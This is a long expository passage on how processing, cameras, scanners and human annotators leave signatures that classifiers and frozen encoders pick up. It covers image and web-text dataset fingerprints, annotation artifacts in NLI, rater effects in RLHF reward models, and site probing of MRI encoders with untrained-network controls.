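The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. An autoencoder converts an image into a shorter code and rebuilds the image from it, which should remove some compression artifacts. Zeng and colleagues take the small drop in accuracy as a sign that technical traces matter less than content. But a good autoencoder preserves blur, so any trace that takes the form of blur could survive.

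### The traces of resizing

Saleknia and Sabokrou's critique, *What Are We Really Measuring?* (April 2026), focuses on blur. The large collections contain images of different sizes, but networks usually need inputs of one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers resize everything first. Shrinking a large photograph to that size keeps it sharp, while enlarging a thumbnail blurs it. The resized images therefore still carry information about their original size, which changing the colours or adding noise does not reliably remove.

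To test whether networks use this information, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to tell YFCC, CC and DataComp images apart, then gave them computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size most typical of DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 made at 640 by 640, a size more typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. This is good evidence that the networks rely on original size when they have no other cues, but it doesn't show how often original size determines their answer for a real photograph.

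Two further experiments are less clear. In one, the researchers shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, and accuracy fell from 84–87 percent to 68–72 percent. Shrinking an image makes the traces of resizing more uniform, but it also destroys real detail. In the other, they shrank each image, enlarged it to its original size and kept only the difference between the two versions. Networks trained on these differences scored 88 to 89 percent, better than on the original images. The differences still contain some content, because the lost detail includes the edges of objects, and outlines alone were enough for 73 percent accuracy in the earlier study. But the amount of detail lost depends directly on an image's original size, which may be why the differences were so easy to classify.

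Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure content alone. They computed embeddings with DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, and grouped them into three clusters without using the source labels. Even with the best possible matching of clusters to collections, only 47.0 percent of images were in the right cluster. They conclude that most of the apparent difference between the collections disappears without the labels.

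That conclusion goes too far, because clustering finds the largest divisions among the images, which may be unrelated to their source. Suppose two collections each contain half animals and half vehicles. Outdoor scenes make up 80 percent of one collection and 20 percent of the other. An algorithm looking for two clusters might separate animals from vehicles, which would match the collections no better than chance, while a classifier that checked for outdoor scenes would identify the correct collection 80 percent of the time. The captions, which gave 63.8 percent, are better evidence of how much the content differs.

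In a separate test, the clustering method was not affected by traces of resizing. Saleknia and Sabokrou used a network to increase the resolution of DataComp images without changing what they showed. A linear probe on DINOv2's embeddings distinguished the originals from the higher-resolution versions with 76.6 percent accuracy, while clustering scored 50.0 percent, which is chance. The probe's result shows that technical traces remain even in embeddings chosen for capturing content. But a method that misses this difference could also miss an equally large difference in content.

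Differences in the content selected for each collection reflect the world it samples. YFCC would still have more outdoor scenes if every picture had come from the same camera in the same file format. Differences in original size, resizing and compression come from the apparatus. Each kind of signal is enough to identify the collections well above chance, but nobody has established how much each contributes to the 82 to 85 percent accuracy on whole images. The two are also probably correlated, since an online shop's thumbnail of a shoe, for example, is both a small file and a picture of a product.

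### Text from the same web

Classifiers can also recognize which dataset a text came from. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied seven datasets used to pretrain language models. All seven were made from Common Crawl by extracting text, removing duplicates and filtering out poor material. A small language model trained as a classifier distinguished between C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three of the most similar datasets, with 74.8 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it scored about 87 percent, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63 percent.

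Some of the signatures come from processing. The text extractor used for the DCLM-Baseline dataset very often puts line breaks between sentences, which makes the dataset's texts easy to recognize. Other signatures come from selection. FineWeb-Edu contains mostly educational and scientific pages because it was filtered for them.

To separate the effects of layout and content in C4 and FineWeb, Mansour and Heckel changed the texts and retrained the classifier. Removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting reduced accuracy from 87.4 to 72.4 percent. A classifier given only word counts, without order or layout, reached 63.5 percent. Mansour and Heckel also had a language model rewrite every text. Accuracy was 83.2 percent when they told it to keep the structure and 66.0 percent when they told it to avoid unnecessary formatting. Layout evidently accounts for a good part of the difference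 between the datasets, but they also differ in vocabulary and subject matter.

These signatures carry over into the output of models trained on the data. Mansour and Heckel took three language models, one pretrained on each of RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. They gave each model a single token (a word or part of one) and let it continue. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.2 percent of the generated texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.8 percent of the original texts. A language model can therefore reproduce the quirks of the software that prepared its training text, as well as the subjects the text covers.

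The researchers used the same approach to estimate the proportions of different sources in a model's training data. They classified text generated by two models trained on known mixtures of sources such as books, code and Wikipedia. The estimated proportions were close to the true ones for most sources. The classifier's main error was assigning some Common Crawl text to C4, which is a filtered part of Common Crawl.

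A difference between two models' outputs does not by itself prove that their training data differed. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models from scratch on identical text and then trained classifiers to recognize each model's output. With three models to choose from, accuracy was 55.6 percent when the models differed in size and 46.1 percent when they differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. This objection does not apply to Mansour and Heckel's 89.2 percent, because their classifier was not trained on any model's output and so could not have learned the quirks of a particular training run.

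### Camera and compression in frozen encoders

Researchers train a dataset classifier to find signatures in the data, so it can reveal which signatures are there but not whether a model trained for another purpose encodes them. Liu and He came closer to testing this when they trained a linear probe on a frozen encoder that had learned from ImageNet without labels. The probe distinguished YFCC, CC and DataComp with 76.2 percent accuracy, but it could have been using the content of the images.

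Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, designed experiments to exclude content. They tested 47 frozen encoders of three types:

- *Supervised* encoders (11 of the 47) learned to assign photographs to labelled categories.
- *Self-supervised* encoders (12), including DINOv2, learned from images without labels.
- *Vision-language* encoders (24), including OpenAI's CLIP, learned to match images with their captions.

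The researchers first studied processing, which they could control. They took images from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, and altered each training image with a randomly chosen setting. There were six JPEG settings, three levels of sharpening, three sizes, and four methods of interpolation, the calculation that fills in pixels when software resizes an image. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to predict the setting. Because the settings were random and unrelated to a picture's subject, the classifier could do better than chance only if the embeddings contained information about the processing.

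Using the best vision-language encoders, the classifier identified the JPEG setting, the sharpening and the size with more than 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Chance accuracy was 17 percent for JPEG and 33 percent for the other two. Many of these changes are hard or impossible for a person to see. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, though the best encoders still did well above chance. Some supervised encoders also scored highly, mostly those based on the ConvNeXt network design. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

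To study cameras, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr images whose files recorded the camera and its settings. They took at most ten images a month from any photographer, and never had the same photographer in both the training and test data. Because the photographs already existed, the researchers couldn't assign cameras at random, so a probe could still predict the camera from an image's content. People may use a long lens mainly for birds, for example, so a probe could predict the lens by recognizing a bird.

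To deal with this, the researchers masked the central 95 percent of every image, leaving only a thin frame. They chose this amount because it left the encoders unable to recognize what ImageNet pictures showed. A linear classifier still identified the manufacturer from nine options more than 20 percent of the time for every vision-language encoder, and more than 30 percent for some, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Not all supervised encoders reached 20 percent, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30 percent.

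These scores are much lower than those for processing, but most of each image was masked. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which fits the researchers' concern that subjects and cameras are correlated. The mask may not remove that correlation completely, since a strip of blue along the top edge could still suggest a landscape. A collection of ImageNet pictures that other researchers rephotographed under deliberately varied camera settings provides a check. Aperture, shutter speed and light sensitivity could be predicted well above chance from all three types of encoder, though the settings covered a wider range than on Flickr and may have been easier to detect.

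### When compression changes the answer

Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier to test whether these traces affect predictions. It compares a test image's embedding with those of labelled training images and predicts the most common label among the closest ones. They kept the pictures the same and changed only which training images had been processed in the same way as the test image.

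As a simplified example, suppose the test image is a dog, and its embedding is at distance 1.0 from the nearest dog and 1.2 from the nearest wolf when all the images have the same compression. Suppose a difference in compression adds 0.5 to any distance. The table shows four of the study's setups, with a classifier that uses only the nearest image.

| Setup | Compression of the dogs | Compression of the wolves | Distance to dog | Distance to wolf | Prediction |
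|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All same | Same as test image | Same as test image | 1.0 | 1.2 | Dog |
| All different | Different | Different | 1.5 | 1.7 | Dog |
| Only correct class same | Same as test image | Different | 1.0 | 1.7 | Dog, by a wider margin |
| Only wrong classes same | Different | Same as test image | 1.5 | 1.2 | Wolf |

In the real experiments, accuracy was usually only slightly lower when all the training images were processed differently from the test image, and also only slightly lower in a fifth setup, which assigned processing at random. But for some encoders it changed substantially when processing correlated with the label, rising when only the correct class shared the test image's processing and falling when only the wrong classes did. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made little difference. Vision-language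 encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

This is evidence of reliance on the processing, because the predictions changed when the researchers changed it. It also shows a weakness in ordinary robustness tests, which typically alter all the test images and measure the drop in accuracy. These tests match the "all different" setup, where the extra distance applies to every training image and largely cancels out.

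Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the last two setups in the table are extreme, since they require a different training set for each test image. However, a dataset could create both at once if its sick and healthy patients came from different hospitals that compress their files differently. An image of a new sick patient from the hospital that supplied the sick cases would be processed like the correct class and be easy to classify, while one from the other hospital would be processed like the wrong class.

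The result applies most directly to systems that compare embeddings as they are, such as image search. A classifier trained on the embeddings could learn to give compression little weight, provided compression did not predict the label in its training data.

### The same scene through two cameras

The team also built a crossed dataset for cameras, called PairCams, with 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The photographers used automatic settings and no flash.

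Ramos and colleagues used one photograph from a pair as a search query and checked whether its partner, always taken with the other type of camera, had the most similar embedding in a database. In one version of the test, the rest of the database also came from that other type of camera. In the second, it came from the same type as the query. An encoder that responded only to the scene would do equally well in both.

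All 47 encoders did worse when the other photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. At least one encoder was nearly perfect in the easier version but found the right partner less than 85 percent of the time in the harder one. The gap was largest for vision-language encoders. They could place a picture of a different scene closer to the query than a nearly identical picture of the same scene, just because the different scene was taken with a camera similar to the query's.

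The embeddings therefore encode the type of camera, and the search results depend on it. Both types photographed the same scenes, so the difference comes from the equipment. The experiment does not show which part of the equipment is responsible, because the smartphones and the older cameras differ in their lenses, their sensors and the software that turns the sensor's signal into a picture.

### Why vision-language encoders are more sensitive

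The most likely explanation is how developers train the encoders. Self-supervised training often alters an image by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours, and rewards the network for giving the altered versions similar embeddings. This encourages the network to discard whatever the alterations change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved the same principle for pairs of views. CLIP and similar models usually learn from images with little alteration, so their training does not discourage them from encoding compression or sharpness.

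Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-style encoder on about 15 million images, with and without strong changes to colour and blur, both from scratch and starting from an existing model. Training with these changes greatly reduced how well a probe could identify the processing and how much processing affected the nearest-neighbour predictions. It reduced the traces of cameras and camera settings less, and less consistently. Blurring and recolouring an image imitate some effects of software but may not imitate the differences between two lenses or sensors.

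The explanation is also incomplete, because Google's SigLIP, a vision-language encoder trained without heavy alterations, encodes less about JPEG compression than other vision-language encoders. The researchers could not find the cause, partly because retraining such models is expensive and their developers often keep the training data private.

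## Learning the annotator instead of the task

Text datasets carry traces of the people who made them as well as the software that prepared them, so people can be part of the measurement apparatus. For some datasets, people write the sentences, and a writer's style can give away the right answer. For others, people label existing texts, and a model trained on the labels learns to predict those people's judgments.

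### Guessing the answer without reading the question

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral) given another, the premise. Researchers built two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by showing online workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

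Nobody can do natural language inference properly without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It still chose the right label for 67.0 percent of SNLI's test examples, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3 percent. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label.

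The workers had fallen into habits, which the paper calls *annotation artifacts*. To write an entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a detail like "tall" or "sad", or gave a reason for an action. For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody", or wrote that someone in a busy scene was sleeping. Length was also a clue to the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral.

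SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The example premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors". Both words later became strong signs of entailment. Artifacts can come from the task's design as well as from the workers.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full inference models relied on these habits by dividing the test examples into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7 percent on its hard ones. The gap suggests that the model used the same clues, though some hard examples may be difficult for other reasons. Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear only in the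 other two classes, and a model could use it to rule out contradiction.

Another approach is to ask workers for examples that fool an existing model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset collected this way in three rounds. A language model trained on it scored 51.0, 42.6 and 41.5 percent on the three rounds when given only the hypotheses, and 71.3, 43.3 and 43.0 percent when given the premises as well. The clues in the hypotheses were weaker than in SNLI, but adding the premises barely raised the scores in the last two rounds. A low hypothesis-only score therefore does not guarantee that a model has learned to use the premise.

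### Recognizing individual writers

Many workers shared the habits in SNLI. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for habits peculiar to individuals. They studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). A few workers had written most of the questions in the last two. In each experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the dataset.

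They first tested whether adding an identifier for the writer to each example's text helps the model. The last column of the table is from their third experiment.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | Change in accuracy on unseen writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
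| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets when the model was given the writer's identifier, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). An identifier can help the model interpret a writer's wording. Suppose one worker uses "not" only in contradictions, while another uses it equally often in all three kinds of sentence. "Not" then indicates a contradiction if the first worker wrote the sentence but is little help if the second did, so the model predicts more accurately when it has the writer's identifier.

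Models in ordinary use do not receive an identifier, so the second experiment tested whether BERT could recognize writers from the text. The researchers trained it to name the five most productive writers in each dataset and to label everyone else "other". They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of a writer's examples and rarely credits that writer with someone else's. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA's top writers and below 0.5 on MultiNLI's. It scored 0.8 on OpenBookQA's most productive writer, who wrote 24 percent of the examples. As with a dataset classifier, high scores do not show that a model trained to answer questions uses the cues that identify writers.

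The third experiment tested how well models handle writers they have never seen. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues formed five groups of five less productive writers. They held out one group at a time, trained on everyone else, and compared accuracy on the held-out group with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by at least 12 points for every group. On the other two datasets, it fell for about half the groups and rose for the rest. The OpenBookQA groups had only about 40 to 130 questions each, so the individual figures are imprecise, but large drops in all five groups are unlikely to be a coincidence.

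They also held out each of the five most productive writers in turn. Accuracy fell in only 7 of these 15 tests, but the results are hard to interpret because some people write easier questions than others. So the researchers moved 10, 20 or 30 percent of the held-out writer's examples into the training set, and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If a writer's questions are simply difficult, training on a few of them should not help much. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all the top writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MultiNLI.

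Models trained on the two question sets evidently learned something specific to each writer, which may include favourite subjects as well as style. These writer-specific patterns are weaker in MultiNLI, probably because it has far more examples and depends less on a few people.

### Testing on new annotators

Geva and colleagues recommend that no annotator contribute to both the training set and the test set. This *annotator-disjoint split* tests whether a model works on examples from new annotators, much as testing at a new hospital shows whether it works with new scanners. The split is easy to create if the dataset's creators record who produced each example. Researchers still use it. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), for example, includes a split in which each annotator appears in only one of the training, validation and test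 sets.

The split exposes only habits that differ between people. A new worker given SNLI's instructions would probably also write "nobody" in contradictions, so a model that relied on the word would still pass the test. Finding shared habits requires a different test, such as hiding the premise from the model.

### Language models as writers

Many researchers now have language models write their examples. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) SNLI's instructions and a third of its training premises. BERT classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone reached 86 to 96 percent accuracy on the generated datasets, compared with 72 percent on the human-written sentences.

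Wrong labels do not explain the difference, because when the researchers checked 300 examples from each dataset, they agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels and 92.7 percent of SNLI's. But the generated sentences were repetitive. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, often to contradict whatever the people in the premise were doing. A simple classifier limited to ten words exceeded 60 percent accuracy on each generated dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

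Testing on a held-out language model's output would miss much of this, because the models' sentences shared many patterns. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones. A classifier trained on human sentences scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (88 percent) than on new human ones (72 percent), so GPT-4's sentences seem to exaggerate patterns already present in human writing. The exact percentages may not hold for current models, or for datasets whose makers filter the output.

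### When people supply only the labels

Annotators can leave their own patterns in the labels even when they write none of the text. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, compared how different groups of annotators had labelled the same Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers labelled 16.93 percent of the comments toxic, while non-native speakers labelled 11.80 percent toxic. Because both groups labelled the same comments, the gap must come mainly from differences between the annotators. A model trained only on the native speakers' labels would probably flag more comments than one trained only on the non-native speakers' labels.

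A model can also learn the tendencies of individual annotators. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave BERT a learned vector for each annotator and another summarizing that person's labels on other texts. On a dataset of tweets whose sentiment 1,481 people had rated on a five-point scale, accuracy at predicting each person's label rose from 47.1 to 64.6 percent for annotators who were also in the training data, but fell from 43.9 to 37.9 percent for new ones. On four other datasets, the loss for new annotators was less than one percentage point.

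In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model can predict a new annotator's labels from age, gender, race and education. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B on five datasets covering politeness, offensiveness and similar judgments. When the test annotators had also appeared in training, adding demographic details improved the predictions, and adding an annotator identifier improved them much more. With new annotators, neither gave a meaningful improvement. The identifier could not have helped there because the model had never seen it. But the demographic details should have helped if the model had learned how different groups tend to judge.

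The researchers then compared annotators whose combination of details was unique in the test set with those who shared a common one. Only the first group showed consistent gains. The model had mostly used the details to identify individual annotators. Without the annotator-disjoint split, someone could easily have concluded that it had learned the views of demographic groups.

### Raters in reward models

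Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Any rater habit that the reward model learns can therefore affect the chatbot.

Suppose a strict rater scores mostly medical answers and a lenient one scores mostly poems. A reward model trained on the pooled scores could learn to score poems higher. Asking each rater to choose between two answers to the same question avoids this problem, because the rater's strictness affects both answers equally.

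Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured such differences in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. He modelled the score that rater *j* gives an answer as

score = *α*<sub>*j*</sub> × reward + *β*<sub>*j*</sub> + noise,

where the reward is the reward model's output, *β*<sub>*j*</sub> is the rater's baseline, and *α*<sub>*j*</sub> is how much the rater's score rises when the reward rises by one.

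A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so Raj moved each rater's estimates towards the population average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight *τ*² / (*τ*² + *V*), where *τ*² is the variance between raters and *V* is the error variance of that estimate, and the population average gets the rest. The rater's own estimate therefore counts for half if the two variances are equal, and for a quarter if *V* is three times as large as *τ*².

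Across 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a score was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with the adjusted lines, which is 8.58 percent lower than with one line for everyone. Most of the gain came from the baselines, and that part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers.

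The correction did not change which of two answers the reward model scored higher, because adding a constant to a rater's scores or multiplying them by a positive number leaves their order the same. The model's ranking matched the raters' on 68.34 percent of pairs both before and after the correction. Demographics were again a poor substitute for information about the individual rater. Of six characteristics tested, only gender had a statistically reliable relationship with the baseline, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variation.

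Raters also differ in how consistently they choose the answer they value more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that ignoring differences between annotators can bias the estimated rewards. Removing unreliable raters may not work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much each rater's harm ratings varied within a theme with a random baseline. Most raters were more consistent than the baseline, but the scores formed a continuous range with no separate group of bad raters.

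An annotator's standards may also shift during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that such shifts could distort the labels and carry over into the reward model. An annotator-disjoint split would not reveal the problem if tiredness affected all annotators similarly.

Language models used as raters each have their own pattern of strictness. *Rating the Raters* (2026) studies nine language models that judged comments on ten items related to hate speech, using a method from educational testing that separates how severe a comment is from how strict the rater is. For each of the 90 combinations of model and item, it estimates whether the model was stricter or more lenient than its overall strictness would predict. Thirty of these differences were statistically significant. Correcting each model's labels for its overall strictness would therefore leave part of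 its pattern in the labels, and a new model trained on them could learn it.

### When the annotator is part of the subject

Many researchers object to treating all annotator disagreement as error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on the subject, many associated with *perspectivism*, the view that people who disagree about a subjective question may all be right about their own reactions, so their disagreement is information about them. Taking a majority vote discards that information, and tends to discard minority views first. One study in the survey found that members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. Treating the academics' labels as the truth would have hidden what the community members knew.

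The argument is strong for questions such as whether a comment is offensive. Offence is a reaction, so the person reacting is part of the state of the world *w* that the label records, not part of the apparatus *a*. An annotator's signature is a defect only if the label was meant to record something other than the annotator's reaction. A pneumonia label is supposed to describe the patient's lungs, and a model that predicts what a particular radiologist would believe will repeat that radiologist's mistakes. The writers' signatures in OpenBookQA are also a defect, because a worker's phrasing has no bearing on the science.

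Differences between annotators are harder to classify in natural language inference. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) analyses a dataset in which four people judged sentence pairs and explained their choices. One chose "neutral" more often than the others and "entailment" less often, while another chose "contradiction" the most. These differences could be errors, or the annotators could have different but reasonable standards for when one sentence follows from another.

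For chatbots, whether a rater's disagreement with the designers is a mistake depends on why developers consult raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Disagreement is a mistake in the first case, but in the third it may be a reason to change the chatbot.

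Perspectivists still have to separate a person's view from the way that person fills in a form. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four tasks, and they warn that disagreement can reflect fatigue or confusion. Asking the same question twice can expose random inconsistency, but it cannot explain a stable difference. For example, the scores alone cannot show whether a PRISM rater with a low baseline is hard to please, which is a fact about the person's preferences, or avoids the top of the scale, which is an effect of the measurement.

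## Reading the scanner from frozen models, with controls

Like annotators, who leave traces in text and labels, scanners leave traces in images, and a frozen encoder can pass these on to every task that reuses its embeddings. Brain imaging is convenient for studying this because researchers often pool scans from many hospitals and record where each one was made. It is easy to test whether an encoder retains information about the site, but harder to tell whether that information comes from training.

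### Probing for site, step by step

Rahbar tested three encoders on structural MRI scans, which show the anatomy of the brain. The scans came from ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II, two public collections for autism research. The main comparisons used six sites from each, with no site in common, and the ABIDE-I group had 546 people. All three encoders had the same design, SwinUNETR. One had learned from about 41,000 brain scans and another from CT scans, while the third had random weights and no training at all. The procedure was as follows:

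1. Freeze the encoder and run every scan through it. SwinUNETR has five stages, and each produces a three-dimensional grid with 48 to 768 numbers at every position.
2. Average each of these numbers over all positions. This gives one vector per person at each stage.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the site from the vectors of 70 percent of the people, and test it on the other 30 percent. Do the same for sex and autism diagnosis, and use a linear regression for age.
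4. Correct the balanced accuracy for chance, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect.
5. Repeat with 50 random divisions of the people and average the scores.

With six sites, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.167, so 0.963 becomes (0.963 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.956. The score for age is *R*², the share of the variation in age that the regression explains, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

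On ABIDE-I, site scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, depending on the encoder and the stage. The best score for sex, age or diagnosis at any stage was 0.41. On ABIDE-II, site scores reached about 0.9, and the best clinical or demographic score was 0.55. A small neural network predicted the site hardly better than the linear probe, so the site information was already easy to read with a linear probe.

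Someone who saw only the results for the two pretrained encoders could reasonably conclude that pretraining had taught them to recognize scanners.

### Why probe accuracy needs a baseline

Language researchers had already encountered this problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model. Such a probe may succeed because the embedding represents parts of speech, or because it identifies the word and the probe has memorized that word's usual part of speech.

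To measure memorization, Hewitt and Liang invented *control tasks*. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

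A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network could therefore have achieved much more of its real-task score by memorizing than the linear probe could.

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. The linear probe for parts of speech still scored 96.3 percent, less than one point below its score on the trained network. Parts of speech were evidently easy to predict before the network had learned anything.

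Later work disputed the design of the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that random tags make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, yet in a control task it always has the same tag, so memorization is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task. By that measure it was the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone, since an embedding that identifies each word clearly could make the tags easier to memorize.

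*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings, instead of by accuracy. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score than a simple one with the same accuracy.

Memorization is less of a concern for site probes because no one in the test set appears in the training set. It is harder to determine what the encoder contributed.

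### An untrained copy and a tiny image

A high site score could mean that pretraining taught the encoder to extract the site, that the encoder's design preserves it whatever the weights are, or that the site is already obvious in the scan. Rahbar ran the same probe on the untrained encoder to test the first explanation and on the raw image to test whether a network was needed. The table gives scores for the encoders' last stage.

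| Input to the probe | Site, ABIDE-I | Best other score, ABIDE-I | Site, ABIDE-II | Best other score, ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretrained on brain scans | 0.948 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Encoder pretrained on CT scans | 0.926 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.956 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Raw image, 12×12×12 voxels | 0.95 | 0.33 | Not tested | Not tested |

The untrained encoder did as well as the pretrained ones, so the site signal did not require pretraining. The result also did not depend on a single set of random weights. Untrained networks of two other designs, each with three sets of random weights, averaged 0.92 and 0.99 on a smaller group of 331 people.

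Random weights can preserve a difference between sites because they still combine the values in the image. Suppose two regions have average brightness 0.6 and 0.3 in scans from site A, and 0.4 and 0.5 in scans from site B. A random unit that multiplies the first value by 0.7 and the second by −0.2, then adds the results, outputs 0.36 for A and 0.18 for B. An encoder with hundreds of such units gives a linear probe many differences it can use to distinguish the sites.

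For the raw-image control, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12×12×12 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and gave the 1,728 brightness values directly to the probe. The probe scored 0.95 for site, 0.33 for sex and 0.07 for age, so it could predict the site without a network or fine anatomical detail.

Rahbar did not remove the skull, correct uneven brightness or align the scans to a common template, which may have made this easier. So even a tiny image could show how the head sat in the frame or how much of the neck the scan included. Cleaner scans might give a lower score, but many people who use a frozen encoder would also use minimally prepared scans.

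The controls show that the signal is in the scans, so a developer has to change the input, train the encoder to ignore the site, or remove the site information afterwards. If pretraining had created the signal, different training data might have prevented it.

Scores close to 1 weaken this comparison because they leave little room for pretraining to raise them. However, the encoder pretrained on brain scans was also within 0.03 of the untrained one at the first three stages on ABIDE-I, where scores were lower. The CT-pretrained encoder scored 0.06 higher than the untrained one at the second stage. Pretraining may therefore make site somewhat easier to read at some stages, but two pretrained encoders of one design cannot show what happens in other designs.

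### How a single split can mislead

Rahbar also checked whether pretraining helped with sex, age or diagnosis. Two pretrained encoders, three attributes and five stages gave 30 comparisons with the untrained encoder. On one random split of the people, the pretrained encoder scored at least 0.05 higher in five of the 30 comparisons. The largest lead was for autism diagnosis at the second stage, where the encoder pretrained on brain scans scored 0.241 and the untrained one scored 0.084.

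That lead shrank from 0.157 to 0.023 when averaged over 50 splits. The pretrained encoder was ahead by at least 0.05 in only one of the 30 comparisons, and the untrained encoder was ahead by that much in nine.

The test set was small enough, at 30 percent of 546 people, or about 164, to produce such leads by chance. If a probe guesses between two equally common diagnoses, the standard deviation of its balanced accuracy is about √(0.25/164), or 0.039. Correcting for chance with two categories doubles this to 0.078. Testing both encoders on the same people removes some of the noise from their difference, but picking the largest of 30 differences tends to select one inflated by chance. The site result is steadier because the correction multiplies errors by only 1.2 with six categories, and because accuracy near 100 percent varies less.

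The clinical comparison remains inconclusive even after averaging over splits. All the encoders predicted the clinical attributes weakly, so a modest benefit from pretraining could have gone undetected.

### Scanner or people?

The sites also scanned different people. To see whether this explained the site signal, Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings and probed for site again. For example, if one number in the embedding rises with age and one site scanned mostly children, the probe could use that number to recognize the site. Subtracting the part of the number that age predicts prevents this.

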